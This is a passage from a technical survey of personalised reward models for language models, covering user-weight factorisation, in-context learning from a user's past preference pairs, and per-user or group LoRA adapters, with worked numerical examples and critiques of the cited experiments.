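Here φ(x, y) is the response's list of scores along the shared directions, and w_u is the list of weights for user u. Take the two directions imagined earlier, length and the use of personal details. Response A scores 2 and 0, and response B scores 1 and 1. Two users might then rank the pair as follows:

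| User | Weight on length | Weight on personal details | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 18% |

Both users like long answers, but the second cares more about personal details and so will probably choose B.

Once training has fixed the directions, fitting the weights of a new user is ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Subtract B's scores from A's to get a list of differences d, which is (1, −1) here. The predicted probability is

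P(user u chooses A) = sigmoid(w_u · d)

For every pair in the user's history, the difference d and the choice are known, and only the weights w_u are unknown. The differences are the regression's inputs, the choices are the outcomes and the weights are the coefficients. The regression has no constant term, because swapping A and B must turn a probability of 82% into 18%. The loss is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and a computer can fit the weights almost instantly.

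The model can still overfit a short history. With 32 directions and 10 pairs, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce all 10 choices, even if the user chose at random. The loss also keeps falling as these weights grow, so the model becomes more and more confident. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, penalizes large weights, which keeps predictions moderate until there is enough evidence.

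The choice of pairs in the history also matters. In the example, a single choice of A doesn't show whether the user likes length or dislikes personal details. A pair of equally long responses, only one of which uses personal details, would separate the two. PReF applies this principle by asking about the pair for which the weights that are still plausible give the most different predictions. The PReF paper reports that 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate a user's weights.

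### Four versions of the idea

Barreto and colleagues, who call this design a reward-feature model, let each weight be positive or negative, as does PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. Fitting a new user is still a convex problem, but the restriction limits which tastes the model can represent. The first user in the table has a negative weight on personal details, and LoRe could represent this taste only if it had learned another direction that gives personal details a lower score. In LoRe, the score difference is also a weighted average of the differences along each direction, so the model must predict A for every possible user whenever all the directions favour A.

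LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) is a different method from LoRA, despite the similar name. LoRe treats users' scores as a table with a row for each user and a column for each response, and it assumes the table is low-rank, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same few rows. LoRA adds a low-rank correction to a neural network's weight matrix. A developer can use both, and Bose and colleagues list LoRA as one option for training the backbone beneath LoRe's scoring directions.

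*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, but applies them to prototypes, which are typical users learned during training. In one version, PAL-A, each user has an ideal point in a space of responses, and the score depends on how close a response is to it. This suits a user who wants answers that are neither too short nor too long. However, the ideal point passes through a neural network before the comparison, so fitting a new user is no longer plain logistic regression. In the other version, PAL-B, each prototype scores the response directly and the user's weights mix the scores, which makes it a special case of the formula above.

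Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on Reddit summaries with simulated users, most of whom preferred longer summaries and the rest shorter ones. It correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for seen users and 91.6% for unseen users, compared with 91.0% and 55.3% for Li and colleagues' user embeddings. The gap on unseen users is mostly because PAL-B received 10 choices from each of them, whereas Li and colleagues' method used none and fell back on its generic embedding. The simulated users also differed only in the length they preferred, which 10 choices should easily reveal.

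### Learning the scoring directions

Fitting weights is easy only because the directions are already fixed. Training has to find the directions and all the users' weights together, and this problem is not convex, so different random starting values can lead to different results. PReF's performance differed greatly between runs. Its training now starts from a table of which response each user chose in each pair. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that account for most of the table, and training then refines them on the actual choices. The decomposition is why PReF needs several users to judge the same pairs.

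The learned directions are also not unique. In the two-direction example, a model could replace "length" and "personal details" with their sum and their difference, adjust each user's weights to match, and make exactly the same predictions. A single learned direction therefore may not correspond to anything a person could name, even when the model predicts well.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, using a related design in which the weights on several scoring heads depend on the prompt instead of the user. With ordinary training, the model weighted the heads almost evenly, and they behaved much alike. When the team added penalties that favour using few heads per prompt and making the heads differ from each other, the heads specialised in recognisable subjects such as cooking. Accuracy on the original task fell from 72.9% to 70.2%,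 but adapting the model to new preferences with 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points without the penalties. Directions that overlap less may therefore be easier to recombine for a new user, although the team changed only how the model weights its heads for each prompt and did not fit fixed weights for each person.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether a model can learn useful directions without user labels. They refitted the final layer of a shared reward model to each new user from 10 choices. The refitted models predicted no better than the shared one. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users cannot capture how users differ. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, which is that 10 choices are far too few to fit the layer's 1,024 weights per user. Their reward-feature model had only 32 weights per user.

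### Meta Reward Modeling

When a new user has a short history, the starting values of their weights have a large influence on the result. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the seen users' weights. Cai and colleagues instead train the starting values, in a method called Meta Reward Modeling.

Training imitates the arrival of new users. The method takes one seen user, gives them the current starting weights w₀ and improves the weights with a single adjustment based on 10% of that user's pairs:

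w_u = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on those pairs)

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The method then measures the loss of the adjusted weights on the user's other pairs, and changes w₀ and the scoring directions to reduce that loss. Repeating this over many users favours a starting point from which one small step lowers a user's loss.

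In the earlier example, suppose w₀ is (0.75, 0.75), which gives each response a 50% chance, and a new user chooses A. With α = 1, the step moves the weights to (1.25, 0.25), and the predicted chance that this user chooses A rises to 73%. Both weights change by 0.5 because the choice is evidence both that the user likes length and that the user dislikes personal details.

Cai and colleagues also give users whose loss stays high after the adjustment more influence in training, so that the method does not improve its average performance by neglecting people with unusual tastes. They use only two scoring directions because more brought no noticeable gain.

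On unseen PRISM users, the full method predicted 64.9% of choices, compared with 63.1% without the trained starting point and 64.5% without the extra emphasis on difficult users. Much of the gain may come from a better starting point for everyone rather than from adapting to individuals. On PRISM, the method takes one step per user with α at 0.001, which would change few predictions unless the directions produce very large scores. But Cai and colleagues found that the method's advantage grew when unseen users supplied more choices, which suggests that adaptation contributes something. Predicting each user's choices with another user's adapted weights would help show how much.

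### More raters or more choices from each

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model on simulated users. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, average word length, share of adverbs and number of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, which makes 8,192 possible users, and always chooses the response with the higher total score. They trained the model on about 60,000 pairs of responses, judged by 20 to 100 of these users, and then adapted it to 500 others. The model had no access to the 13 features and had to learn its own features from the users' choices.

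| Choices from each new user | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Most of the gain comes within the first 30 choices, although the result for 30 varied widely across the five runs (the 99% interval is almost 8 points either way). The curve is steepest for histories of 5 to 15 pairs, which are common in practice. Singling out one of 8,192 users takes at least 13 choices, by the earlier counting argument.

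In a less artificial test, the team used public reward models as users, leaving one out of training each time and then adapting to it with 50 of its choices. User weights matched or beat the shared model in most cases, after the team had removed pairs with little disagreement. Gains have been much smaller on real people's choices, which are a harder test.

Accuracy on new users also rose with the number of raters, the users who supplied the training data. The team's theory predicts this. It puts a limit on how far a model's average loss on the training data can differ from its average loss across the whole population:

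gap ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of pairs from each. W measures how much the loss varies across one rater's pairs, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. The value of g depends only on how certain the limit has to be. More pairs per rater shrink W/n but don't change B, so with a fixed group of raters some error remains however many pairs each one provides. Adding raters shrinks the whole expression towards zero.

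For a fixed number of pairs, the limit is therefore lowest when every pair comes from a different rater. Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01, and a developer can pay for 100,000 pairs. At 95% certainty, the limit is about five times as high with 1,000 raters judging 100 pairs each as with 100,000 raters judging one each. By this measure, PRISM's 1,500 participants are a better source than a handful of Reddit TL;DR annotators who each made thousands of choices.

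But a developer who followed this advice literally could not train user weights, because one choice per rater gives almost no information about that rater's weights. The limit applies to a model that is already fixed, and does not count the pairs needed to fit each person's weights. The experiment does not test the advice either. Barreto and colleagues kept the number of pairs per rater roughly constant as they added raters, so the runs with 100 raters used about five times as many training examples as those with 20. The results show that adding raters helps when each one judges the same number of pairs, but not how to divide a fixed budget between recruiting people and asking each of them more questions.

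## In-context learning from a user's past choices

A language model can take a user's history as text in its prompt, whereas user weights have to be fitted for each new user. Suppose the user who asked about the presentation next asks how to organise a weekend of studying. The prompt would contain the presentation question, both plans and a label showing that the user chose A. Any other past pairs would follow in the same format. The studying question would come last, with its two answers but no label, and the model would predict the missing label.

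### Reading out a prediction

The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to have it state a choice. Ryan and colleagues give the model a conversation and two responses, ask for one to three guesses about what the person likes, and require the answer to end in "First" or "Second". This works with any chatbot, including those available only through a company's interface. But a model may favour whichever response comes first, so careful users of this method ask twice with the order swapped.

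The other read-out is a reward score. The model takes the history, the new prompt and one response as input and scores that response, as an ordinary reward model does. The order of the two new responses cannot matter because the model scores each one separately. However, an off-the-shelf chatbot has no scoring layer, so this version needs training and access to the model's parameters.

Either way, the model has to process the whole history. A question with two answers of about 250 words each is roughly 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so 10 pairs take 7,000 tokens and 100 pairs take 70,000. Many current models accept prompts of that length, but researchers often train reward models on much shorter ones. Ryan and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 11 pairs.

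Predicting 1,000 choices with 100 past pairs in the prompt each time would require processing 70 million tokens for a single user. A developer can avoid most of this processing by storing the model's intermediate results for the history and reusing them, if every prompt starts with the same pairs. A model with 32 weights per user stores only those weights for each person and processes only the new pair.

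### PersonaJudge

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 32 professional annotators. They judged responses from Anthropic's HH dataset, 700 conversations for helpfulness and another 700 for harmlessness, with three annotators per conversation. Each task had 21 annotators who made 100 judgments each, for a total of 4,200 judgments, and ten people did both tasks. Annotators could choose response A, response B or neutral, so guessing gives 33% accuracy and the scores are not comparable with pairwise accuracy.

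To study how each annotator decided, the team also logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses (interface telemetry). Afterwards, annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. A judgment took just under a minute, and the explanation took about five more minutes.

The model first reads some of the annotator's past judgments, labelled only as "preference" or "no preference", and predicts whether this person would have a preference on the new pair. If it predicts a preference, a new prompt shows judgments in which the person picked a side, and the model predicts which response they would pick. The examples came from 40 of the annotator's judgments, and the team tested predictions on the other 60. It tried 64 setups, varying the number of examples (one, two, four or eight), the combination of information (four options) and the model. The four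 models were released between October 2024 and April 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier.

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and telemetry | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

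These are averages over the four models and, where there were examples, over the four numbers of examples. Spoken reasoning helped most, while telemetry lowered accuracy. The team recommends Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and the reasoning behind them. This setup scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. But with 64 setups, some will do well by luck. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three setups on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significantly better than the same model without examples.

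Some of the gain probably comes from learning that most annotators often choose neutral, which has little to do with individual taste. The annotators chose neutral in 44% of harmlessness judgments and 31% of helpfulness judgments. The models chose it at most 4% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% of the time with them.

PersonaJudge did about as well as a baseline that always predicts the annotator's most common label. Averaged over all 64 setups, PersonaJudge was 1.9 points less accurate than the baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The prompt design may have contributed to this, because in the first step the team balanced neutral and non-neutral examples where possible. The prompt therefore did not show how often the annotator chose neutral, which is information the baseline uses.

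He and colleagues also examined judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged that pair. PersonaJudge predicted the annotator's label in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. The team points out that always predicting the majority label would get none right. However, random guessing among three labels would get 33% right, so this is weak evidence that the model captured what was distinctive about the person.

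### Accuracy with more examples

The strongest evidence that PersonaJudge learned something specific to each annotator comes from a control that used other annotators' examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the judgments where this comparison was possible.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness, own examples | Harmlessness, other people's | Helpfulness, own examples | Helpfulness, other people's |
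|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

With eight examples, predictions were about 4 points more accurate when the examples came from the annotator rather than from other people. He et al. write that this advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more, as it should if the model is learning about the person. This holds for harmlessness, but for helpfulness the advantage was already 4.0 points with one example. Part of that may come from two helpfulness annotators who hardly ever chose neutral. The team skipped the first step for them, so predictions based on their own examples were never neutral, regardless of what the examples showed. In both tasks, accuracy rose little after four examples.

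Ryan and colleagues tested a wider range, from 2 to 15 past pairs, using SynthesizeMe prompts and Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional pair, and with five pairs the model was more accurate than it was without any history. On PRISM, accuracy did not rise in this way. The researchers think this is because PRISM participants had only about six conversations each, so additional pairs often came from a conversation the model had already seen.

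Each point on the Chatbot Arena curve includes only users with at least that many past pairs. A user needs about 21 pairs in total to have 15 available as history, and the median user in the benchmark has 7. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on a small number of heavy users, whose choices may be easier to predict for reasons other than their longer history.

*P-GenRM* reports a much steeper rise in accuracy on the same dataset. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) trained to use one, two, three or four past pairs were 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% accurate. According to the paper, three choices are the minimum for judging whether a user is consistent, but it is still surprising that the third pair adds 8 points and the fourth adds nothing. The developers chose three pairs because of this result. Since 72.7% is also the method's main score on Chatbot Arena, they appear to have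 chosen the setting using their test data.

None of these tests is many-shot, with dozens of examples or more in the prompt. He and colleagues had 40 judgments per person but never put more than eight in a prompt. Ryan and colleagues note that academic researchers have no data from real users over hundreds of conversations. However, the histories in Community Alignment and Reddit TL;DR are long enough to test prompts with dozens of examples. The models in these curves are also more than 18 months old, so these results don't show how accurate a current model would be with 100 of a user's pairs in its prompt.

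### Choosing which pairs to include

If the whole history would take too many tokens, a developer can retrieve only the past pairs most similar to the new one. The system compares the embedding of each past prompt with that of the new prompt and adds the closest pairs, for example the top five, to the language model's prompt. At 700 tokens a pair, five pairs take 3,500 tokens, compared with 70,000 for the whole history.

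Retrieval may help because people want different things in different situations. *P-GenRM* gives the example of a user who prefers short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. A pair from the wrong situation could mislead the model. But retrieval also favours near-duplicates, and if Ryan and colleagues are right about PRISM, several pairs on one topic may be little better than one. The selected pairs also change with every question, so the system can no longer reuse its stored computations for the history.

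P-GenRM picks pairs at random, and so does PersonaJudge, except that it balances the labels. SynthesizeMe tries different sets of examples and keeps the set that gives the best predictions. None of these methods chooses pairs by similarity, so their results don't show whether doing so would help.

### Condensing the history into a description

SynthesizeMe puts a written persona and selected pairs in the prompt. To build the persona, Ryan and colleagues have a language model predict the user's past choices without any information about the user, and explain each prediction. They discard the explanations that led to wrong predictions. They do this for ten random subsets of the user's history and keep the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user, held out for validation. The model writes the persona from this set. They then run ten more trials, with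 the persona in the prompt, to choose the example pairs.

Validation is meant to stop the model from inventing reasons, but it uses very little data. For the median Chatbot Arena user, the explanations come from three or four pairs, and only one or two pairs are used to choose among the ten candidate sets. Many candidates will tie, and the winner may be chosen by chance.

Ryan and colleagues also used an automatic search to improve the instructions for writing personas. The resulting instructions for Llama-3.1-8B tell the model to imagine it is a detective who is investigating a series of "eerie and surreal events" and needs a profile of the person to solve the case. Instructions that the search found with PRISM users also worked on Chatbot Arena.

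The personas seem to be only slightly specific to their users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona was a strong match for this statement. It judged personas written by Llama-3.3-70B to be a strong match for 56% of their own users and 46% to 47% of randomly chosen users, so much of what a persona contains must be true of many people. When the team grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, 93 valued analytical depth and only 8 valued humour.

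The example pairs helped accuracy more than the personas did. With Llama-3.3-70B on Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 62.0% with examples, whether or not a persona was added. It was 53.7% with a persona alone, below the 56.7% with no information about the user. This fits Gârbacea's concern that summarising a history loses information. The way the summary is written may also matter. PLUS trains a model to write summaries that help predict the user's choices, whereas SynthesizeMe only searches for better instructions.

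### Reasoning from a persona and from similar users

*P-GenRM* writes a new persona for every question instead of keeping one per user. The model reads the question and three of the user's past pairs, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, and turns the description into weighted criteria. It then scores each response in text and predicts that the user will choose the one with the higher score. In one example from the paper, a user asks for music recommendations, and the model gives helpfulness a weight of 30 and factual accuracy 20. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the model raises factual accuracy to 25 and adds openness to philosophical discussion with a weight of 15.

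The prompt can also include the user's stated wishes and their ratings of how much qualities such as creativity mattered to them, both of which PRISM collected. The model then has information beyond the user's past choices, so comparing it with a method that receives only pairs is not quite fair.

Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate examples of this reasoning written by OpenAI's o3, after the developers have filtered them. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of

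reward = 0.5 × (how well the reasoning covers the user's stated preferences) + 1.0 × (1 if the chosen response scores higher, otherwise 0)

Another language model supplies the first number, from 0 to 1. The final stage raises the share of difficult pairs and drops the first term, so only correct predictions count.

At prediction time, the system can repeat the process and average the scores, because the model may infer a different persona each time. It can also use the preferences of similar users. The developers sorted users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences. For each new pair, the system finds the most similar users in the nearest cluster, scores the responses as it would for each of them, and adds their average score to the user's average. The two averages have equal weight, regardless of how many scores each includes.

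Borrowing from similar users adds little in the paper's results. On Chatbot Arena, 16 repetitions for the user plus 8 similar users gave 75.9% accuracy, while 32 repetitions for the user alone gave 75.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Similar users alone gave only 66.9%. Most of the improvement over a single prediction therefore seems to come from averaging several guesses about the same person. However, borrowing reaches about the same accuracy with fewer repetitions, which saves computing time.

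### Training a model to learn from examples

Ordinary language models are trained to continue text, so any skill they have at inferring one person's taste from labelled pairs is a by-product. Several methods train for this skill directly. They give the model some of one user's choices, train it to predict another choice by the same user, and repeat this with other users. Meta Reward Modeling, described earlier, trains in a similar way but adapts to a new user by adjusting weights, whereas the methods below adapt only through the model's input.

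Group preference optimization was designed to predict how different groups answer survey questions, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to preference pairs. A language model first compresses each past pair into one embedding. A separate, much smaller network then takes these embeddings and their labels, plus the embedding of the new pair, and predicts the new pair's label. The network receives no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling the history cannot change the prediction. A history of 100 pairs takes up 100 positions in the small network instead of 70,000 tokens. However, the network can use only the details of a response that the embedding retains.

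Few-shot preference optimization, from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trains the language model itself. The prompt contains a few of a user's labelled pairs and a new question, and training makes the response this user chose more likely and the rejected one less likely. The trained model has no separate layer for scores. Its score for a response is

score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

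where β is a fixed scaling factor. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the first scores higher by β × log 4, or about 1.4β. The same model can therefore both predict choices and write responses for the user.

This kind of training needs many users, so Singh and colleagues simulated them and generated more than a million choices. The first descriptions of these users were too vague. If a description didn't mention diet, for instance, the simulated user might prefer vegan recipes in one pair of responses and a steakhouse in another. The team had GPT-4o add details to each description until the description settled such choices. Average entropy, which measured how much repeated choices varied, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single choice, that is like going from a 66% to a 97% chance of picking the same response. The team also regenerated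 data when users disagreed too much, because the model can apply what it learns from one user to another only if the two have something in common.

Simulated users who are consistent and partly agree with each other are good for training, but they are easier to predict than people. Singh and colleagues also tested the method on 50 real people, who preferred its responses to the original model's 68% of the time. That test measured how well the model writes for a user, but not how accurately it predicts the user's choices.

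### Can a model infer tastes from choices alone?

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone are not enough for people whose tastes differ from those in the training data. Their proof concerns a simplified, one-layer version of the network inside a language model. For each past pair, let d be the list of differences between the two responses, as in the calculation of user weights, and let z be +1 if the user chose A and −1 if the user chose B. The simplified model predicts

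P(user chooses A) = sigmoid((average of z × d over the history) · U d_new)

where U is a table of numbers that training fixes for all users. The history enters only through the average of z × d, and this average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference.

Suppose a user has a weight of 4 on one scoring direction and 1 on another, and each past pair differs by one point in only one of them. The user picks the higher-scoring response 98% of the time when the pair differs in the first direction and 73% of the time when it differs in the second. The average values of z are then 0.96 and 0.46, a ratio of about 2 to 1, while the true weights have a ratio of 4 to 1. If response A in a new pair is one point better in the first direction and three points worse in the second, A scores higher than B under the true weights (4 − 3 = 1) but lower under the averages (0.96 − 3 × 0.46 =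 −0.42). Choosing U to boost the first direction would fix this case but make predictions worse for a user with the weights reversed.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation from choices alone is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". Their proof does not support so broad a claim. Given enough of the same choices, logistic regression would recover the weights of 4 and 1, because it maps a 98% rate to a weight of 4 and a 73% rate to a weight of 1. The choices therefore contain the necessary information, but the simplified model cannot extract it. The team found a similar problem in GPT-2, a full language model from 2019. Its accuracy was 92.5% on simulated users like those in its training data and 69.4% on users with different tastes. But a model trained on a narrow range of users might fail on others for many reasons.

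Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, dividing the average choice by the average time gives a number exactly proportional to the difference in score, which removes the distortion in the example. They tested this with GPT-2 on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods.

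| Past choices in the prompt | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

These figures are for people who were not in the training data. It is unclear whether response times would help as much with AI responses. Choosing between snacks takes seconds, while the time spent on two long answers depends heavily on their length and the user's reading speed. In PersonaJudge, adding telemetry that included timings lowered accuracy, although the models received raw event logs instead of one number per choice.

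### Reversing the labels

A model that learns a user's taste from past choices should change its predictions if those choices are reversed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* with reward models that read four past pairs of responses. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on simulated users from three datasets: PersonalLLM and the two-user and four-user versions of UF-P. Then they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the past pairs without changing the text. They kept only the swaps for which every simulated user consistent with the new history would make the opposite choice on the new pair. Every prediction that was correct before the swap should therefore have changed, but on average only 14.05% did.

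Wang and colleagues checked whether the models were ignoring the history by measuring its effect on training accuracy. On the two-user dataset, the history raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, and the Llama model's from 49.6% to 99.8%. The team concludes that the models used the content of the past pairs without learning which responses the user had preferred. The models may have relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history.

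On the two-user dataset, accuracy on new pairs was only 53.3% for Qwen and 51.9% for Llama, so almost none of what the models gained from the history in training helped on new pairs. Memorization is a likely explanation for this shortcut. Wang and colleagues drew the four past pairs from a pool of 100, which allows almost 4 million combinations, so a combination could identify a single training example. A model could then learn the right answer for each combination without learning anything about the user.

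The low accuracy also makes the reversal result less surprising. A shared reward model scores 50% on the two-user dataset, which indicates that the two users nearly always disagree. A model that ignored the labels would be right about half the time by chance, and its predictions would not change when the labels did. The test is more informative for models that predict well, because it can show whether their accuracy comes from learning the user's preferences.

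Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. With an explicit instruction in both training and testing, the share of the Qwen model's predictions that changed rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on the two-user dataset but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on the four-user one. Using the labels to change the model's parameters did help. In the team's own method, each past pair temporarily adjusts some of the weights by a small amount, in one direction for the chosen response and in the opposite direction for the rejected one. Reversing the labels reverses the adjustment, and 77.8% of correct predictions then changed. Accuracy on new pairs was also higher.

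These results may not apply to large language models. The two models in the test are hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones and read only four pairs. The team also retrained them to output scores, whereas a large model can reason in words about why a user chose one response over another. PersonaJudge offers indirect evidence about larger models. Replacing a person's examples with other people's lowered accuracy by about 3 points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness, so using the person's own examples helped slightly. Reversing the labels in a real person's history would test more directly whether a large model's predictions depend on the labels. It would not show whether the new predictions were right, because nobody knows what a person with the opposite history would choose.

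## Fine-tuning a reward model with low-rank adapters

Unlike a prompt or a set of user weights, an adapter changes how the model processes the text, so it can learn distinctions that the original model does not make.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers that represents the text and turns it into another list. LoRA, which dates from 2021, freezes W and adds a correction:

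W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r, so the product BA is the same size as W. The engineer chooses the rank r and the scaling factor α before training. At rank 8, A and B contain 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4% as many.

The low rank makes the correction somewhat less flexible. A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 8, and B turns those 8 into changes to the 4,096 outgoing ones. At each weight matrix, the correction can therefore depend on only eight features of the input, although training determines which eight.

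### One training step

Engineers normally fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially makes the same predictions as the original.

Suppose a small model represents each response by two numbers, one for length and one for personal details, as in the earlier example of user weights. The user chose response (2, 0) and rejected response (1, 1). W leaves these numbers unchanged and the scoring head adds them, so both responses score 2 and the model gives the user's choice a 50% chance. The adapter has rank 1 and α = 1, with A = (0.5, −0.5) and B = (0, 0).

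Training calculates the loss on this pair and then works backwards through the model to find how each number in A and B affects it, a procedure called backpropagation. For B, the resulting step is

change in B = learning rate × (1 − p) × (A · chosen − A · rejected) × head

where p is the predicted chance of the user's choice (0.5) and the head's weights are (1, 1). A gives 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. With a learning rate of 1, B becomes (0.5, 0.5). The correction now adds one point to the chosen response and nothing to the other, so the scores are 3 and 2 and the predicted chance rises to 73%.

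A does not change in this step, because changing it has no effect on the scores while B is zero. From the second step on, both change. If A had started at (0.5, 0.5), it would have given 1 for both responses, and the step would have changed nothing. At higher ranks, at least one row of A will almost certainly give different values for the two responses.

Fine-tuning a full-size model does this in dozens of matrices at once and has to run the calculation back through the model's layers at every step, so it takes much more computation than fitting user weights.

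### Everybody's pairs, a group's or one user's

LoRA's algebra is the same whether the pairs come from one user or many, so a paper that uses LoRA may not be personalising anything. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), for example, studies a reward model that picks the best of several candidate texts for a user. Removing the model's adapter lowered the word overlap between the picks and the reference texts by 3.43%, and the paper concludes that adapting the model to individual users is necessary. But removing an adapter trained on everyone's pairs would probably also make the picks worse, so this experiment alone does not show that the adapter had learned anything personal.

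A shared reward model uses a single adapter trained on pairs from many people. The developer stores only that adapter and needs no record of who made which choice. The shared model in *PEBS* is Qwen2.5-7B with a rank-32 adapter, trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs in about 75 minutes on one H100 chip. Its accuracy on people outside the training data is 64.00% (95% interval 62.7% to 65.3%), about 3 points higher than that of a similarly trained model with 0.5 billion parameters.

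Even a pooled adapter can overfit to the people it was trained on. The same model scored 68.3% on another set of PRISM pairs from 1,394 participants, including most or all of the 1,113 in the training data. If the two sets of pairs are otherwise alike, the model scored about 69% on people in its training data and 64% on everyone else.

Training one adapter per group requires enough choices from each user to assign them to a group, and enough pairs in each group to train on. The developer stores one adapter per group and a record of each user's group. A small group's adapter can overfit, and a user in the wrong group gets the wrong predictions. Demographics may be a poor basis for the groups. *PEBS* tested whether six characteristics, including age and political orientation, were related to how participants used PRISM's rating scale. The only reliable link was between gender and how high participants'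 scores were overall, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped 21 Reddit TL;DR annotators by their choices and trained a separate reward model for each of two groups. The group models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three scores are close to chance, even though the busiest annotators in the dataset agree with the majority more than 80% of the time. The models had apparently learned little of what annotators have in common, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether grouping helps. The paper does not mention LoRA.

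Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, found much larger differences with LoRA, though their users were simulated. The 40 users formed four equal groups, each preferring either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones. They trained adapters for a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, in three ways, then fine-tuned each set of adapters on individual users' pairs for ten steps.

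| Starting point | Accuracy before the user's own training | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on everybody's pairs together | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| One model per group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| One model, averaged from users' separate updates | 50.40% | 93.45% |

The model in the last row was trained with federated averaging. A server sends the model to each user's device, which trains it on that user's pairs without the choices leaving the device. The server then averages the results and repeats the process. Kim and colleagues argue that opposite preferences cancel out in the average, while the ability to recognise humour survives because training on any user's pairs requires it. The averaged model's scores for two responses typically differed by only 2.4 points, so a few training steps could reverse their order. The typical difference was about 16 points in the model trained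 on everybody's pairs together.

That model may have failed because only one user judged each pair. For each of the two preferences, the 40 users judged 650 pairs each, making 26,000 judgements, exactly the number of prompts. With one judgement per pair, the model could memorise each choice instead of learning how opinion was divided. This would explain why its scores for the two responses in a new pair were so far apart but right only half the time.

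The experiment suggests that individual users may not need a group adapter if they start from a good shared one, although the shared adapter's advantage weakens when the groups are unequal in size. Ten training steps can also use more than ten pairs, and each simulated user had about 1,200 training pairs, roughly a hundred times the 5 to 15 pairs per user that Ryan and colleagues describe.

A separate adapter for each user has the greatest risk of overfitting, because it learns from that person's pairs alone. The developer also has to store one for every user. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) shows why a few pairs can be misleading. One annotator preferred numbered steps in a lasagne recipe, but preferred prose to a numbered list in advice on last-minute cramming. An adapter can represent both preferences, because the model processes the prompt and the response together. But an adapter trained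 only on the recipe pair would probably learn that the annotator likes numbered lists.

### Sharing half of the adapter

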